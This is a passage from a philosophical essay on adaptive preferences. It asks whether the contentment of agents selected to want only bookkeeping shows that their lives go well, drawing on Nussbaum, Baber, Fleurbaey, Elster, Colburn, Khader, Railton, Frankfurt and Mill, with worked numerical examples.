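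The case of the women in Andhra Pradesh is a problem for anyone who judges lives by felt satisfaction, because by that measure the programme left them worse off, at least until the water arrived. Nussbaum thought the programme did them good, and she explained why by appealing to an idea of what human beings should be able to do and be, which she set out elsewhere as a list of capabilities. She also drew the constitutive conclusion, arguing that if we take people's existing preferences as the measure of their good, we cannot criticise the unjust institutions that shaped those preferences.

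### Life after a disabling accident

Psychologists have studied adaptation more directly in people who become disabled. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 lottery winners and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the winners at 4.00. The gap between the victims and the controls is hard to reconcile with the way people often cite the study, as evidence that paralysis makes little lasting difference to happiness. The victims' average was still above the midpoint of the scale, and they expected to be slightly happier in the future than the controls did. But they evidently saw the accident as a loss, since they rated their past happiness at 4.41, against the controls' 3.32.

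That study interviewed people only once, after their accidents. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, used surveys that questioned the same people every year. He followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they acquired a long-term disability, and 272 Britons for about three and a half years before and five years after. Their reported well-being fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over time. (A person one standard deviation below the average is less satisfied than about five sixths of the population.) So at least some serious losses seem to lower people's reported well-being for years.

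It is also risky to attribute any remaining contentment to lowered expectations. Some disabled people may rate their lives highly because their lives are good, and outsiders may overlook this because they think mainly about the disability. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that a theory like Nussbaum's would dismiss many physically disabled people's preferences as adaptive. Anyone who dismisses these preferences needs a reason independent of the ratings to think that the lives are poor.

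### Making the best of a bad job

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, the philosopher H. E. Baber (2017) disputes Nussbaum's interpretation of her examples, arguing that most of the women in them never changed what they preferred. In Baber's view, they were making the best of bad options, and the preference standard already counts them as deprived.

Baber distinguishes preferring something from yearning for it. In her account, a preference is always for one thing over another, and to have it is to be disposed to choose the first after proper deliberation and with all the relevant information. Baber is on a diet and has trained herself to stop craving bread and cheese and head straight for the vegetables. But if she could eat cheese without gaining weight, she would. She has got rid of the yearning but not the preference, and it would be better for her to have the cheese.

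She writes out Jayamma's ranking in the same way:

- a better job, without feeling outraged or frustrated
- her current lousy job, without feeling outraged or frustrated
- her current lousy job, with those feelings

Jayamma has no better job available, so by not getting upset she gets the best outcome she can reach. Vasanti prefers a home without beatings to a home with occasional beatings, and prefers either to having no home. She stayed because she believed, with good reason, that she would otherwise be destitute, and she left when it turned out that her family would take her back. Baber thinks the women in Andhra Pradesh would probably never have told an interviewer that they enjoyed malnutrition and did not want clean water.

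Baber's example of a real change of preference is the bank employees taken hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and later said that in such a situation your values and morals change in some way. Unlike Vasanti, who left when she had the chance, the hostages turned down help when it came.

The satisfaction score can reflect Jayamma's deprivation only if the judge includes outcomes that she cannot reach. Suppose her utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 3 and 0. If the judge considers only the two she can reach, her score is (3 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 1.0. If the judge also includes the better job, her score is 0.3. Baber points out that unless outcomes are limited to the reachable ones, preferences have no top or bottom, since a person could always do better or worse. She therefore treats preference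 satisfaction as a way to tell which of two situations is better for someone, not how well off that person is overall. The preference standard is meant to do more than make such comparisons, so its defender has to decide which unreachable outcomes to include.

Baber's definition also makes it hard to prove her wrong. If someone chooses differently after learning something relevant, the new choice can always count as what they preferred all along. In Nigeria, for example, the share of women who said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013. Baber suggests that many women who approve of beatings in such surveys are reporting the local rules, and that education makes people aware of other ways to live. But the share would also have fallen if women's values had changed. Baber complains that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what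 she thought her rights were, but Baber's own account of what the women would have said is also a guess, though a plausible one.

If the guess is right, Nussbaum's cases support only the evidential conclusion that the women's silence was a poor guide to how their lives were going. A judge who had known their full preference rankings would have seen that they were deprived.

### Equivalent income

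Some welfare economists have tried to recover such rankings and measure the loss. *What good is happiness?* (Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq, 2008) compares an average person in Sierra Leone, with a life expectancy of 41.8 years and an income of $806, with an Icelandic graduate, with a life expectancy of 81.5 years and an income of $36,510. Even if each had adapted to her situation and both reported the same satisfaction, both would very probably still prefer the Icelandic life. Declaring the two lives equally good in order to respect their judgment would be odd, because it would overrule that preference.

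In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on the life she has, her ranking of possible lives, and her frame of reference, which includes her own past and the people she compares herself with. Adaptation can change the frame of reference without changing the ranking, so they propose to rely on the ranking by calculating an equivalent income. This is the income that, together with good health, a person would find exactly as good as her actual income with her actual health. *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach* (Fleurbaey 2008) describes this as adjusting her ordinary income by what she would be willing to pay.

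Suppose a woman ranks lives by multiplying her income by a health index h, which is 1 for good health. She earns 20,000 a year. An illness then lowers her h to 0.6, and her income stays the same. Her equivalent income y\* solves

y\* × 1 = 20,000 × 0.6,

so it is 12,000, and she would give up as much as 8,000 a year to be well again. Suppose too that when an interviewer asks how satisfied she is, she divides the value of her life by the value she has come to expect and multiplies by ten.

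| | Value of her life | Value she expects | Reported satisfaction | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the illness | 20,000 | 25,000 | 8.0 | 20,000 |
| Soon after it begins | 12,000 | 25,000 | 4.8 | 12,000 |
| Some years later | 12,000 | 15,000 | 8.0 | 12,000 |

Her reported satisfaction has fully recovered because she expects less, but she would still pay 8,000 a year for good health. An official who used her satisfaction score to decide whether treatment would benefit her might conclude that she had nothing to gain. In *Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care*, Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues use the method to help determine how much weight each patient's gains should get in such decisions.

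It may seem simpler to say that one person is better off than another whenever both would rather have her life. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq show that this rule conflicts with respecting each person's ranking of her own possible lives. Suppose Anna and Ben can each be rich and sickly or poor and healthy, with health measured from 0 to 10:

- Rich Anna has 30,000 and health 3, and rich Ben has 29,000 and health 2. Both prefer Anna's life, so she is better off.
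- Poor Anna has 10,000 and health 8, and poor Ben has 11,000 and health 9. Both prefer Ben's life, so he is better off.

Suppose that Ben cares mostly about money and would rather be rich, while Anna cares mostly about health and would rather be poor. Then rich Anna is better off than rich Ben, rich Ben than poor Ben, poor Ben than poor Anna, and poor Anna than rich Anna, which is a circle. Equivalent income avoids the circle by comparing people's incomes directly only when both are in good health. For any other situation, it uses the person's own ranking to find the income that, combined with good health, they would consider equally good. Choosing good health as the reference point is an ethical judgment that doesn't follow from the rankings.

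Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2022), in *Measuring Well-Being and Lives Worth Living*, also found that ranking people by equivalent income can place someone whose life is not worth living by her own standard above someone whose life is. Suppose one person has an equivalent income of 12,000 but thinks life is worth living only above 15,000, while another has 10,000 and a threshold of 5,000. The first person ranks higher. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere propose subtracting each person's threshold from their equivalent income, which gives −3,000 and 5,000 and reverses the order.

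Adaptation can also affect the information that a preference standard relies on. *What good is happiness?* tries to infer people's rankings from a 2000 survey of 5,340 Russians by estimating how satisfaction varied with spending, health, housing and unemployment. It then has to separate people's preferences from their aspirations. But the respondents assessed their own health. If the widows of Singur had taken part, nearly all of them might have been recorded as healthy, and the method would have found no loss of health to put a price on.

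### When no other wish is left

Baber and the economists both look for a preference that has survived adaptation. The woman in the table no longer expects to be well, but she would still pay to be well. If a love of music is merely suppressed in one of Bostrom's workers, she might give up a large part of her income for an evening at a concert.

Specialists have no such preference to recover. Suppose someone offers a specialist friends, music and shorter hours, describes them fully, and guarantees that her ledgers will stay accurate either way. She is indifferent and would not give up any income for them, so her equivalent income, calculated with a full social life as the reference point, is the same as her actual income. A generalist who has completely lost her other desires, and not merely stopped feeling them, would give the same answers. By Baber's test, both have everything they prefer.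 Someone who thinks their lives are poor cannot appeal to Vasanti or Jayamma, because Vasanti left when she could, and Jayamma, if Baber is right, would have gladly taken a better job.

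## Whether the objection applies to agents who were selected, not adapted

The people in the usual examples of adaptive preferences have features that make it easy to doubt their contentment:

- An earlier self with other wants. The fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them.
- A lost or withheld option. Jayamma had no chance of promotion at the brick kiln.
- A suppressed desire. Vasanti preferred a home without beatings all the time she stayed with her husband.
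- An oppressor. Vasanti's husband gained from her patience.

A specialist descended from specialists has none of these. She never wanted friends or music, so she never gave them up. There may be no concerts where she lives, but she would not have gone to them. By stipulation, no other desire lies beneath her love of ledgers. And competition is not an oppressor, because it consists only of some agents leaving more successors than others. (A company that designed its workers to be willing would be a different case, since somebody would have chosen their wants.)

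When specialists simply leave more successors than generalists, as in the earlier example, nobody gives anything up. This is a reply to a critic who might treat the species as the earlier self and compare humanity to the fox because it once loved music and now loves only ledgers.

Two infants show the difference between adaptation and selection more clearly. One is a generalist who grows up in a town with nothing but ledgers. The other is a specialist who grows up among friends, musicians and libraries. As adults, both want only ledgers. If they had swapped places, the generalist would have come to want much more, while the specialist would still have wanted only ledgers. Even on Bruckner's broad definition, only the generalist's preference could be adaptive, because the specialist's own options did not shape hers. Scarcity may have influenced the specialist's wants too, but only by affecting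 who left successors before she was born.

Selection may produce adapters as well as specialists. Von Weizsäcker argued that selection favours people who come to like what they have. If he is right, competition might fill the future with workers who start life with ordinary wants and quickly lose the ones that go unmet. The objection would apply to these workers as it does to the fox, because they too would have adapted their wants to their options. Specialists are the difficult case because their wants never depended on their own options.

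### How the preference arose

In *Sour grapes*, Elster classifies preferences by their origin. A preference is adaptive, in his sense, if a person's belief that the alternatives are out of reach has changed what she wants through a causal process that operates without her awareness. He contrasts this with character planning, in which a person who knows her limits deliberately cultivates wants she can fulfil. A violinist who knows she will never be a soloist might set out to enjoy playing in an amateur quartet, and on Elster's view this is compatible with her autonomy.

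The specialist does not meet this criterion, because no belief about unavailable options helps to explain why she loves ledgers. She may know that friends are easy to find. A process she did not direct gave her the desire, but this is true of most desires. Ben Colburn (2011) objects in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that people do not consciously cultivate hunger or the wish to sleep, and that only a very austere idea of autonomy would make eating and sleeping suspect.

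Colburn also complains that Elster never says what autonomy is. Elster counts desires as autonomous if they don't come from a short list of bad mechanisms. Selection is not on the list, and we can't tell whether it belongs there without knowing what is wrong with the listed mechanisms.

Elster has another complaint that does carry over to selection. In the preface to *Sour grapes*, he points out that if people's preferences could adapt without limit, a utilitarian trying to satisfy them would have no guidance, since anything she did would succeed. Selection can produce the same result without anyone adapting. Suppose a government is choosing between three economies: one that rewards bookkeeping, one that rewards digging and one that rewards singing. In each, the people who love the rewarded work leave the most successors, and after a few hundred generations everybody has a satisfaction score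 of 1.0. If the populations are equally large, the three futures tie under the preference standard. A critic may find this hard to believe, but a defender can accept it, and the tie does not show that any of the three futures is bad.

Colburn defines an autonomous person as one who decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. To decide for herself, she must be disposed to judge some things valuable if she reflects on what to pursue in life. Her reflection must also be independent, free from influences that would make it wrong to call the decision hers. Colburn argues that covert influence destroys independence. An influence is covert when the explanation of someone's commitment is necessarily hidden from her, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew about it.

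He borrows an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience then want ice cream in the interval. If one of them learns about the trick, she will either find reasons of her own for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden frames alone no longer explain a sincere preference. Similarly, the fox cannot sincerely think the grapes are sour while knowing that he thinks so only because he cannot reach them.

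The specialist can know where her love of ledgers came from. If she is told that she cares about accuracy because accurate bookkeepers left more successors, she can believe it and care as much as before. The explanation will still be correct, just as a hungry person can read about the evolution of appetite and still want lunch for the same evolutionary reason. So the influence on her is not covert. Colburn does not say that only covert influences destroy independence, and a critic might find another kind that applies to her. She might also be unable to reflect on what is valuable, in which case she would not be autonomous, but that would be a limit on her judgement unrelated to adaptation.

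Some philosophers think Colburn's criterion is too severe even for the fox. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn had not shown that anything is wrong with preferences that arise in this way. Colburn's conclusion is also about autonomy, while the dispute over the specialists is about how well their lives go. Someone in the cinema may enjoy an ice cream that she did not autonomously want. A critic who uses Colburn's account against the preference standard therefore has to argue that fulfilling a desire does a person less good, or none, if she did not form it autonomously.

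The philosopher David Enoch proposes that people do not act autonomously on preferences that oppression or injustice shaped in the appropriate way. This might apply to some agents who never adapted. Suppose that for many generations employers killed every worker who asked for an evening off, until only workers with no interest in evenings off were being born. Injustice explains what these descendants want, although nobody has wronged them. It is unclear whether injustice shaped their preferences in "the appropriate way", because in Enoch's central cases the person with the preference is also the victim. In the simpler example, specialists just leave more successors, which need not involve any injustice.

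### What the preference is for

Other accounts depend mainly on the content of a preference. Nussbaum used the idea of adaptive preferences to argue for her list of central capabilities, but she never defined the term. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) reconstructs a definition from her examples and remarks. Nussbaum thought that adapting to one's limits can be good, as when a child gives up his wish to fly like a bird. She thought we need a substantive theory of justice and central goods to distinguish this child from a woman who accepts beatings, and her list supplies one. It includes health, the use of imagination and thought, attachments to other people, and play. If someone has become used to lacking one of these goods and prefers to go without it, her preference does not count when a society makes its choices, although an equally habitual preference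 for having it does.

A specialist could object that she has all the opportunities on the list. Nussbaum asks governments to provide capabilities, meaning real opportunities, and lets people decide whether to use them. The specialist has been offered friendship and has turned it down. But Nussbaum also thinks that a capability has an internal part. A child surrounded by books cannot read them until she has learned how. Terlazzo extends the point to values. If someone grows up to think only of her own interests, putting her among other people does not really make her able to care about them. Terlazzo suggests that an adaptive preference, for Nussbaum, is a failure of internal capability that prevents a person from properly valuing something on the list. A specialist who cannot see any value in friendship fits this description even if she has many chances to make friends.

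It is less clear whether Nussbaum would call the specialist's preference adaptive. All her examples involve people whom others have unjustly deprived. Terlazzo imagines a woman who grew up where everyone expected girls to go to school, but who thinks it morally wrong for women to attend. If conflicting with Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is enough to make a preference adaptive, both this woman and the specialist have adaptive preferences. If the person must also have been deprived, neither the woman nor the specialist raised among musicians has one. Either way, Nussbaum could say that the specialist's life falls short because she lacks a capability on the list.

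Terlazzo thinks using a list this way is disrespectful. Suppose a deprived woman forms a view that conflicts with the list, later gains every opportunity on it, thinks carefully, and keeps her view. On Terlazzo's reading of Nussbaum, her preference still counts as adaptive unless she changes her mind, while someone from a privileged background may hold the same view and count as an authority on her own good. Terlazzo argues that a state owes its citizens better than this, but she allows that one individual may think another is wrong about the good without failing to respect her. A person who doubts that the specialists have good lives is usually expressing this kind of disagreement, not speaking for a state.

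The philosopher Serene Khader gives a more explicit definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which she wrote with development work in mind. In her view, we should worry about preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions that did not support flourishing, and that we would expect the person to change in better conditions.

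The specialist may meet Khader's first two conditions. A life without close relationships plausibly conflicts with basic flourishing, and she may have grown up in a bleak place. But she does not meet the last, because better circumstances would not change what she wants. Khader expects people to move towards flourishing when they get the chance. That is a reasonable generalisation about human beings, but selection could produce agents for whom it is false.

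Terlazzo suggests counting a preference as adaptive if the person would be very unlikely to want to have it after considered reflection in better circumstances. The specialist would want to keep hers, so it would not count as adaptive on this test either.

Another of her papers, *Adaptive preferences* (Terlazzo 2015), helps to explain why. It separates accounts developed as part of a theory of well-being from political accounts, which are meant to help reduce oppression and marginalisation. It matters a great deal to an aid worker whether a woman would want something else if she had the chance, since that helps to show what assistance she would welcome. A condition that is useful for this purpose may be no help in judging whether life is good for someone who would want the same things whatever chances they had.

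The table compares a specialist with a generalist who lost her other desires without noticing.

| Account | When a preference is defective | Generalist who adapted | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | A belief that other options are out of reach causes it, behind her back | Defective | Not defective |
| Colburn | Its explanation would stop being the explanation if she knew about it | Defective | Not defective |
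| Enoch | Injustice shaped it in the appropriate way | Defective if her lack of options was unjust | Not defective, unless selection worked through injustice |
| Khader | It conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones | Defective if her old wants could return | Not defective |
| Nussbaum, as Terlazzo reads her | It fails to value a central capability, perhaps because of deprivation | Defective | Defective if its content is enough; her life falls short either way |

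So the history of the specialist's preference gives a critic very little reason to fault it. A critic who judges lives against a list of goods can still fault her life, but the same criticism would apply if she had adapted to that life or chosen it after years of thought.

### Whether adaptation explains the defect

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues more generally that if the typical examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He does not say whether they are problematic.

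Two of the cases above support him, because in both, what we think of the preference depends on its content. The child who gives up on flying has adapted to his limits, and nothing is wrong with his new preference. The woman who opposes schooling for women has not adapted to anything, since she had every chance to go to school. But if her view would be bad for someone who had grown up without schools, it is hard to see why it should be good for her.

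Adaptation may still matter to how a policy can be justified. Elster objected to excusing the fox's exclusion from the grapes by citing an indifference that the exclusion itself caused. His objection doesn't settle whether the fox would now benefit from eating grapes, and it applies only if somebody excluded him, so it doesn't cover the specialist if nobody has kept the specialist from having friends.

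Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He holds that people's preferences generally give them some reason to act, which other considerations can outweigh, and he sees no grounds for an exception when preferences respond to a person's options. He distinguishes the preferences worth pursuing from the bad ones by whether the person would endorse them on reflection, and the specialist would presumably endorse hers.

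Bruckner considers and rejects the objection that someone who sets very low aspirations to avoid frustration is wasting her life, because what is worth wanting depends partly on her talents. Even if the objection is correct, it applies more clearly to the adapted generalist than to the specialist. The generalist may still have a fine ear and a gift for friendship that are going unused. Rawls's mathematician has an extraordinary talent but uses it to count blades of grass. A specialist may have no other talents, since competition that rewarded only bookkeeping would have done nothing to preserve them. If the grass counter bothers us partly because he is wasting his talent, that part of our reaction should not extend to the specialist.

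### Barnes's warning from disability

A critic who stops appealing to how the preference arose has to say what is wrong with the specialist's life itself. Barnes's work on disability shows how easily this argument can become circular. On one understanding, a preference is adaptive because it is for something worse than the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) describes her objection to using this idea to dismiss disabled people's testimony that their lives go well. A sceptic who does this assumes that disability makes a life worse, which is the claim in dispute. Barnes argues that without independent evidence, we risk letting our biases decide.

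Our reasoning about the specialist can easily become circular in the same way. We disregard her contentment because we think her life is poor, but we are confident of that because we have disregarded the view of the only person living it.

Nussbaum's list gives a practical reason for caution, because it shows that an outsider drawing up a list can mistake a common way of getting something good for the good itself. According to the encyclopedia, early versions included the use of all five senses. Since Nussbaum required every capability on the list for a flourishing life, this implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. From about 2000 she described the capability more broadly, as being able to use the senses, so many more lives could count as flourishing.

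But disabled people often report more than contentment. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could not swallow solid food. She wrote about running her own therapy practice, making art with her mouth, travelling, planting a garden, and taking a blender out to dinner with friends. A sceptic who thinks that friendship, work and play are what matter can conclude from this that she has them. A specialist's account of her own life, however enthusiastic, would be about ledgers, so it would not show the sceptic that she has all of these. Barnes's warning means that the critic needs an independent argument against the specialist's life, but it does not rule one out.

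### Contentment as evidence

Critics can also make a more modest objection, that the specialists' contentment is poor evidence that their lives are good. Its strength depends on how often people are content in good lives and how often they are content in bad ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the life is good, after learning she is content = odds before × P(content | good life) / P(content | bad life)

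Suppose that a life is equally likely to be good or bad, and that people are content with probability 0.9 in good lives and 0.3 in bad ones. Contentment is then three times as likely in a good life as in a bad one, so learning that someone is content raises the probability that their life is good from 0.5 to 0.75. Now suppose that selection has made people content almost regardless of how they live, so that the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97. The ratio is then about 1.02, and learning that someone is content raises the probability that their life is good only from 0.5 to about 0.505.

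| Probability of contentment in a good life | In a bad life | Chance the life is good if she is content | Chance the life is good if she is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.505 | 0.25 |

The last column shows that complaints can still be informative even when contentment is almost uninformative. One discontented specialist would be a fairly strong sign that something was wrong, because discontent is three times as common in bad lives as in good ones.

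Asking more people can also help. If all specialists have equally good or equally bad lives, and a hundred of them independently report that they are content, the probability that their lives are good rises to about 0.89. But the reports of a hundred copies of one mind in identical offices may not be independent. We would also have to know that the chance of reporting contentment is 0.99 for a specialist with a good life and 0.97 for one with a bad life. If both were 0.99, no number of reports would help. To measure these chances, we would need some specialists whose lives we already knew to be good and others whose lives we knew to be bad.

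The gap between the two probabilities depends on what the competition rewarded. If employers copied the workers who seemed most content, contentment would spread through good and bad workplaces alike. If employers ignored mood and copied the best bookkeepers, the workers' moods could still vary with their conditions, and a cheerful workforce would be better evidence of good conditions.

This objection applies to any agents who would be about equally content in good and bad lives, whether adaptation or selection made them so. Unlike the history-based objections, it does not require an earlier self or a hidden influence. But it does not trouble someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants. She can agree that felt contentment is an unreliable sign of a good life, since people can feel content without getting what they want. If the question is about preference satisfaction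 itself, she will reject the figures. For her, nobody in a bad life gets everything she wants, so the probability is 0, not 0.97. She thinks satisfied preferences constitute a good life, rather than being evidence of one, just as scoring more goals constitutes winning a match, so there is no reliability to measure.

The evidential objection can still matter to someone who is unsure which theory is right. Suppose she gives the preference standard a probability of 0.4 and gives 0.6 to another theory, on which getting what one wants is as weak a sign of a good life as in the second row of the table. If she learns that all of a specialist's preferences are satisfied, and this does not change her view of the two theories, the probability that the specialist's life is good is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.505, or about 0.70. If that probability was 0.5 on each theory before she learned this, nearly all of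 the rise comes from the preference standard, because on the other theory the probability rises only to 0.505.

### Human preferences came from selection too

Defenders of the specialists can reply that selection also gave human beings their desires, including, as Bostrom says, their taste for friendship and dancing. If satisfying a desire produced by selection did nobody any good, a generalist would gain as little from her friends as a specialist gains from her ledgers. Hardly anyone believes that, so the fact that selection produced a desire cannot be enough to discredit it.

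Upbringing, argument and choice also shape what human beings want, but this does not help a critic who relies on the history of preferences. Someone whose tastes depend on what her parents could afford and what her town had to offer has had many more chances to stop wanting what she could not get, as the fox did with the grapes, than a specialist who would have wanted ledgers anywhere. By Elster's and Colburn's criteria, the specialist's one desire is probably less open to the objection than many of ours.

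The parity reply is less effective against an objective list theorist. She thinks friendship is good for us independently of our wanting it, so she does not have to defend the process that made us want it. On her view, selection happened to give human beings a taste for many good things and specialists a taste for almost none. But she still has to explain how she knows which things are good, since her conviction that friendship matters presumably owes something to the same evolutionary history. A specialist who drew up a list by consulting her own convictions might put accuracy at the top and leave friendship out.

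The reply also fails to make the specialists' contentment better evidence of how good their lives are. The strength of that evidence depends on how much contentment varies with the quality of a life, wherever the underlying wants came from. Human contentment does vary with circumstances, even though selection shaped it. Lucas found that people who became disabled reported lower well-being for years afterwards. A 2023 review by Avram Hiller, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that in most studies disabled people rate their lives as good but somewhat less good than other people rate theirs, with much lower ratings for certain disabilities. These findings do not settle which lives are better, but they would be surprising if human beings were content with whatever they got. If specialists would be just as content in a dark cellar with a toothache as in a sunny office, their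 contentment is much weaker evidence about their lives than ours is about our own.

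## Counting only informed, endorsed or autonomous preferences

Few defenders of the preference standard count people's wants just as they are. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples of why. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but the wedding would not benefit her because, unknown to her, the marriage would make her unhappy. Someone who has never tasted pineapple doesn't want any, but eating it would benefit him somewhat because he would love it.

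The usual fix is to replace a person's actual preferences with the ones she would have after some improvement, such as learning more. The judge then calculates her satisfaction score from the utilities she would assign to outcomes after the improvement, and so still relies on no one else's preferences. If a suitable improvement would lower the specialists' scores, a defender of the preference standard could agree with critics that the specialists' future is poor, based on the specialists' own improved preferences.

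### Repeated exposure to the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly confronts her desires with the relevant facts, as vividly as she can and at moments when the facts might affect those desires. Nobody tells her what to value. Only the desires that survive this process count as rational.

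The treatment suits desires that a person acquired through some accident of learning. Suppose a boy's father praised him only when he won at chess, and the grown man still enters tournaments he doesn't enjoy. If he reminds himself often enough that his father is dead and nobody else cares whether he wins, the desire may weaken. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the treatment as an attempt to modify idiosyncratic childhood associations, and objects that it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

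A generalist who has adapted to ledgers is a good candidate for treatment, because her old desires may come back after enough evenings of good music and good company. If all ten return and her life still contains only ledgers, she has eleven desires and one of them is met, so her score falls from 1.0 to about 0.09.

A specialist can go through the same treatment and come out unchanged. She learns that friends comfort people in trouble and that songs make people cry, and she accepts all of it. Her love of ledgers didn't come from a childhood association that the treatment could undo, so her score stays at 1.0.

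Her desire has survived exposure to the facts, but it is hard to say what this proves. A desire can survive because its object is worth having, or because facts don't influence it. The craving produced by Parfit's addictive drug would presumably survive for the second reason, since a vivid reminder each morning that the injection brings no pleasure would not change the chemical cause of the craving.

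### Advice from a better-informed self

A fully informed person may want things that do not suit the ignorant person we are judging. For example, someone who knew everything would have no use for the dictionary that the rest of us need. Peter Railton therefore asks what a person's informed self would want her actual self to want. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) retells his example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help the actual Lonnie and would want him to want them. Railton also describes how Lonnie might discover this by himself if he happened to drink some clear liquids, felt better, and gradually came to want them whenever he was ill.

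We can predict the informed Lonnie's advice because we assume that Lonnie wants to be healthy. Zhuang considers a case where the thing in question is good in itself. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks whether an informed David would want the actual David to go.

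Zhuang thinks every answer causes trouble for Railton. If observers can't tell what the informed David would say, the account rests on an unexplained fact about what David himself finds good, and it may be circular. If they can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If they can tell because David would come to love music once he was informed, it is unclear why this matters to the actual David, who may have no feeling for music.

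Railton could probably accept some of this in David's case, since most people turn out to like some music. The specialist's case is harder because the advice depends on how her informed self came to know about music. If her informed self gains the facts but keeps the same motives, she will recommend ledgers. If she also gains an ear for music, she may recommend concerts, but the actual specialist would be bored by them. The specialist could happen to attend many concerts without learning to want more, as Lonnie did after one glass.

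The informed self might recommend acquiring an ear for music first. The specialist already has everything she wants, so the reason would have to be that a life with music is better even for someone who doesn't miss it. Railton himself insisted that a person's good must not be "intolerably alienating" to her. Sobel's example of an unfamiliar good that meets this condition is butter pecan ice cream, which suits someone who has never wanted it if he would like it once he tried it. The specialist, however, has already tried music, and it does not suit her.

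### Wanting one's own wants

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about one's own desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act, while his willing addict is happy with the same craving. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but a defender of the preference standard can borrow the distinction and count only the preferences a person wants to have.

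This would change the verdict on some of the workers Bostrom described. A bookkeeper with an anxious fixation on errors may get everything the fixation drives her towards, and still wish to be rid of it. If we stop counting what the fixation makes her want, she no longer has a perfect score. (Parfit's objection about agony still applies, so the defender would need some way to keep counting a sufferer's desire for her pain to stop.)

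A specialist with only one desire has no desires about her desires. She is what Frankfurt called a wanton, someone who does not care which of her desires move her. A judge must either count her unexamined desire, so that the filter has no effect, or ignore it, which implies that her life contains nothing good for her. A judge who counted only her preferences about her whole life would face the same choice.

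If the bookkeeper were a little more reflective, she would probably like being a person who loves ledgers. A bookkeeper who spent part of each day wishing she were more sociable would get less done, so competition would tend to remove the wish. Bruckner defends adaptive preferences that people would endorse on reflection, and so could hardly reject hers.

It is also unclear why the higher desire should win when the two conflict. Sobel mentions an argument by Michael Smith that philosophers who derive our reasons from our desires have no rationale for siding with a second-order desire against a stronger first-order one. Robert Noggle gives more authority to the desires a person identifies with more strongly. His *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (1999) starts from the thought that the ends we use to evaluate someone's life must not be completely alien to her. That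 is a good reason to listen to the anxious bookkeeper when she disowns her anxiety, and an equally good reason to leave the specialist alone.

### Judges who know both lives

John Stuart Mill proposed a different way to improve on ordinary preferences. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to. Later philosophers extended the idea from pleasures to ways of life, and Sobel traces the full-information theories back to it. The test disqualifies anyone who has experienced only one of the options, including a generalist who has never loved a ledger and a specialist who has never loved a friend.

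Mill also explained why some people who have known both higher and lower pleasures settle for the lower. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies easily without nourishment. He thought people who lost their higher tastes for lack of time or opportunity took up inferior pleasures because they could no longer enjoy any others. Mill wanted judges who were still equally susceptible to both kinds, so a generalist who adapted to ledgers is a bad judge too, even if she remembers the concerts she went to.

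No specialist has ever been susceptible to both, so somebody would have to build one who is. Suppose we give a specialist the generalists' ten desires, each with strength k, and leave her desire for accurate ledgers at strength 3. The generalists' life would fulfil six of the ten desires, worth 6k to her, and the specialists' life would fulfil only the desire for ledgers, worth 3. She prefers the generalists' life if k is above 0.5 and the specialists' life if k is below it. Because k is a fact about the judge, neither life determines which value the builder should choose, and a builder who already favours one life can set k to get the answer he wants.

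Whichever k he chooses, the judge is no longer the specialist whose life we are assessing. She has ten desires that the specialist lacks, and her preference for friends and music shows what would be good for someone with those desires. Zhuang cites Krister Bykvist, who argues that the attitude you would have had towards your life if you had lived differently doesn't make it better or worse for you. If Bykvist is right, it makes no difference that a specialist would have found ledgers tedious if she had grown up to be a music lover.

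Even a judge with the right tastes might be unable to know all the lives she was comparing. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could get an accurate idea of all her possible first kisses, because after a few she could no longer experience another as someone who had never been kissed. In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of that argument on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Gwern says that if a judge lives the lives one after another, her experience of each affects how she experiences the next, and that if she forgets each life before starting the next, she may give different verdicts at different times.

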